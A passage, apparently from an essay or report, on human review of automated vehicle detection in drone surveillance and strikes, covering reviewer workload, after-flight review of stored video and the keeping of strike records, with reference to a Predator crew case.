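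Strikes are rare compared with alerts, so one reviewer could serve several operators. If reviews take up only 10 per cent of the reviewer's time, a request waits about three seconds on average, and the review takes another 30 seconds. A commander whose troops are already under fire might reasonably skip the review, but should have to record the reason.

#### Reviewing stored data after the flight

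Reviewers can use stored video to find misses and duplicates without an operator's time pressure. A larger detector on the ground could first process the four hours of video and flag where its detections differ from the aircraft's. Reviewers can also start from outside evidence. If a patrol finds fresh tyre marks in the wood the next morning, reviewers can check whether a vehicle was visible there and, if so, why it raised no alert.

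For any strike, the force should keep the full video, the alerts, the settings and the messages between those involved. Recordings of the Predator crew's conversation allowed McHale to trace how the warning about children weakened.

These checks can improve the next flight if someone has the authority to act on the results, but they come too late for anyone killed by a strike the day before. If the review shows that the detector found only two of nine vehicles in the wood, the force can lower the detection threshold there or send soldiers to look before the convoy leaves.
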